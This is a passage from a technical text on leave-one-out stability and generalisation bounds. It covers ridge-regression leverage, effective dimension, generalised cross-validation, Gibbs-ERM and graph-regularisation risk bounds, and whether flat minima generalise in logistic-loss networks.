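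Asi and colleagues use the same expansion to publish a single coefficient, such as the effect of a treatment. The data may determine that coefficient well even if they barely determine some of the others, and then the noise can be much smaller than the amount calculated from Λ_min.

### Ridge regression, where the formula is exact

For squared loss we can do the whole calculation without approximation. Let the loss be (w·x − y)² with w0 = 0, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let r_i = y_i − u·x_i be the residual of example i. Its leverage is

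h_ii = x_iᵀ(XᵀX + λnI)⁻¹x_i

The leverage of training point i is the fraction of any change in y_i that shows up in the prediction at x_i. In the coin example with λ = 1, the leverages were 11/30, 1/6 and 11/30.

Now suppose that the model trained without z_i predicts y* at x_i. Put the example back, but with target y* instead of y_i. The model already fits this new example perfectly, so the example doesn't move the minimiser. The prediction y* is therefore also what the full procedure would give if y_i were y*. By the definition of leverage, this differs from the ordinary prediction by h_ii(y* − y_i):

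y* = u·x_i + h_ii(y* − y_i)

Rearranging gives the leave-one-out residual:

y_i − y* = r_i/(1 − h_ii)

So a single fit gives all n leave-one-out errors. For the unpenalised line through the coin flips, the residuals at x = −1, 0 and 1 are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the leverages are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6. The leave-one-out residuals are −2, 1 and −2, and the average of their squares is the 3.00 in the first table.

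Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives this derivation and credits it to Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*. The leave-one-out criterion itself is older. Allen had proposed it in 1974 under the name PRESS, for predicted residual sum of squares. Statisticians of that decade were also using deletion to find unusual data points. Cook proposed refitting a regression without one point and measuring how far the estimate moves, and Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, studied the matrix that has the leverages on its diagonal. None of them was bounding a generalisation gap, but Cook's distance and pointwise hypothesis stability start from the same deletion. The parameters have an exact formula too, which *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves for any set of inputs:

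v = u − (XᵀX + λnI)⁻¹x_i · r_i/(1 − h_ii)

The exact rise in loss at the deleted example is r_i²(1/(1 − h_ii)² − 1). When the leverage h_ii is small, this is about 2h_ii r_i², the value the first-order formula gives. At a leverage of 0.1 the exact rise is 17% larger than this approximation, and at 0.5 it is three times as large.

### Effective dimension

The leverages add up to a simple expression in the eigenvalues of the Hessian:

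Σ h_ii = Σ Λ_j/(Λ_j + 2λ)

The right-hand side is the effective dimension. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is much larger than 2λ, half if the two are equal, and hardly at all if its curvature is much smaller. Hastie shows that the same factors determine how much ridge regression shrinks the fit along each direction. Without the penalty, the effective dimension for the coin flips equals the number of parameters, 2. With λ = 1 it is 0.9.

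The average leverage is the effective dimension divided by n. Golub and colleagues put this average in place of every individual leverage, which gives an estimate of the leave-one-out error from the training error alone:

R_loo ≈ R_emp/(1 − (effective dimension)/n)²

For the coin flips with λ = 1, it gives 0.49/0.7² = 1.00, against an exact value of 0.98. They called the method generalised cross-validation and used it to choose λ. They preferred it to PRESS partly because of an extreme case where each example's only nonzero input is in a coordinate that no other example uses. Deleting an example then makes that coordinate's coefficient zero, so the leave-one-out error is the same for every λ and can't be used to choose one.

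For other losses, we average the first-order formula over the examples. Let C be the average of g_i g_iᵀ, the matrix of second moments of the gradients. The average rise in loss is then about

(1/n) · tr((H + 2λI)⁻¹C)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. If C = H this is exactly the effective dimension divided by n. The two matrices agree on average when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct model, as in logistic regression with the right parameters, and they can differ a lot when the model is wrong.

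Suppose ten eigenvalues of H are 1 and the other 990 are 0, with λ = 0.01 and C = H. The average rise in loss is 10/(1.02n), or about 9.8/n. The bound that uses only the smallest eigenvalue is ρ²/(0.02n). The squared gradient lengths average tr(C) = 10, so ρ² is at least 10 and the bound is at least 500/n. This is at least 51 times the average rise, because the bound treats the whole gradient as if it lay in directions where the gradient is zero.

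The corrected theorem also needs β₁, the change at a fresh example. If fresh gradients have the same second moments, the root-mean-square change there is (1/n)√(Σ Λ_j²/(Λ_j + 2λ)²), which is 3.1/n. With these two values, n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the true error is at most 0.28 above the training error, ignoring terms of order 1/n². Using 500/n for both values gives a vacuous bound of 2.45 on the same gap.

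### Turning averages into risk bounds

Kuzborskij, Cesa-Bianchi and Szepesvári (2019), in *Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle*, proved risk bounds with the effective dimension in place of d. Their learner doesn't minimise F_S. It draws w at random, with probability density proportional to e^(−γF_S(w)), so a large γ concentrates the draws near the minimum. The loss need not be convex, as long as its minima are isolated. For a constant Hessian, they bound the excess error near one minimum by a constant times

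(effective dimension)/γ + γ/√n

Here the Hessian is that of the true error. The best γ gives a bound of n^(−1/4) times the square root of the effective dimension. With n = 10,000 and the eigenvalues above, this is 0.31, whereas using all 1,000 parameters as the dimension would give 3.2. Kuzborskij and colleagues point out that the best known rate for squared loss is n^(−1/2), so their more general bound shrinks more slowly as n grows.

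Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, reaches a risk bound through deletion. The setting is a fixed pool of m images, of which n have labels. A graph links images that random cropping or recolouring could plausibly have produced from the same original, and the penalty λfᵀK⁻¹f discourages scores f that differ across strong links. K is an m × m matrix built from the graph. If the loss changes by at most σ times the change in the score, deleting the label of image i changes its score by at most

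σK_ii/(2λn)

This is the familiar bound for an L2 penalty, with K_ii in the role of the squared length of the input. Since the change is needed only at the deleted example, the bound on the expected leave-one-out error contains the average of K_ii and not its maximum:

E[R_loo] ≤ (lowest penalised error with all m labels) + (σ²/(2λn)) · (1/m)ΣK_ii

The sum of the K_ii is the sum of K's eigenvalues, so every direction again contributes to the bound. Oberman took the argument from Johnson and Zhang's 2007 analysis of learning on graphs. The new part is the interpretation of the first term, which is small if cropping and recolouring rarely link images with different labels. The bound leaves out the curvature of the data, so it can be far larger than the effective dimension would suggest.

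For a fixed λ, the second term shrinks like 1/n. The resulting bound on the classification error keeps that rate only if the graph splits into pieces of similar size, and it covers only images already in the pool. In a simulation with 6,000 points in ten equal classes, the change in score after a deletion fell in proportion to 1/n, as the lemma predicts. The excess loss fell more slowly, which Oberman attributes to K's large diagonal. On CIFAR-10, the graph method reached 90.1% accuracy with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels. Ordinary ridge regression on the same pretrained features did equally well, so the experiment is evidence for the features rather than the graph penalty.

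### Trained networks and flat minima

The measured Hessians of trained image classifiers commonly have a few large eigenvalues, often about as many as there are classes, and a great many near zero. This resembles the example with ten ones and 990 zeros, but when there are many parameters, eigenvalues near zero can still add up to a large effective dimension. If 100 million eigenvalues equal 0.000001 and 2λ = 0.0001, each adds only 0.0099 to the effective dimension, but together they add about 990,000.

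The largest eigenvalue has had more attention because of an old hypothesis that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. This eigenvalue also depends on how the network was trained. Gradient descent with step size η tends to settle where the largest eigenvalue is close to 2/η, so larger steps lead to flatter solutions. The hypothesis can be consistent with the stability formula, even though low curvature lets a single example move the parameters further. The formula depends on the size of the gradients relative to the curvature, so a flat solution can be stable if its gradients are small enough.

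Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation when the loss is logistic, because a network can memorise random labels at a point where the training loss is almost flat. They take n equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with any labels and construct a small network that classifies every example correctly with margin γ. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its training loss is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With n = 100 and γ = 30, this bound is about 0.00000003 times the constant.

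The second derivative of logistic loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It approaches zero as the model becomes certain, whether or not the model is right. The second derivative of squared loss is constant however well the model fits. Earlier work with the same kind of network found that, with squared loss, every solution that fits noisy data exactly must be sharp.

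The same effect makes the first-order removal formula inaccurate. Suppose a parameter w affects only example i, whose loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), and the penalty has 2λn = 0.00134. The minimiser is w = 5, where the loss is 0.007. The first-order formula predicts that deleting the example raises its loss by 0.006. But w returns to 0 and the loss rises to 0.693, an increase about 120 times larger than predicted. This case does not meet the conditions for a local bound, because n times the curvature of the loss at w = 5 is 0.007, far below 1.

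Qiao and Wang also prove two positive results for networks with a single input. First, if the parameters are bounded, as weight decay tends to ensure, the generalisation gap is small for large n. Second, flat solutions come close to the best possible error rate on the part of the input range where the true labels are uncertain, provided training has already found a solution whose excess error tends to zero.
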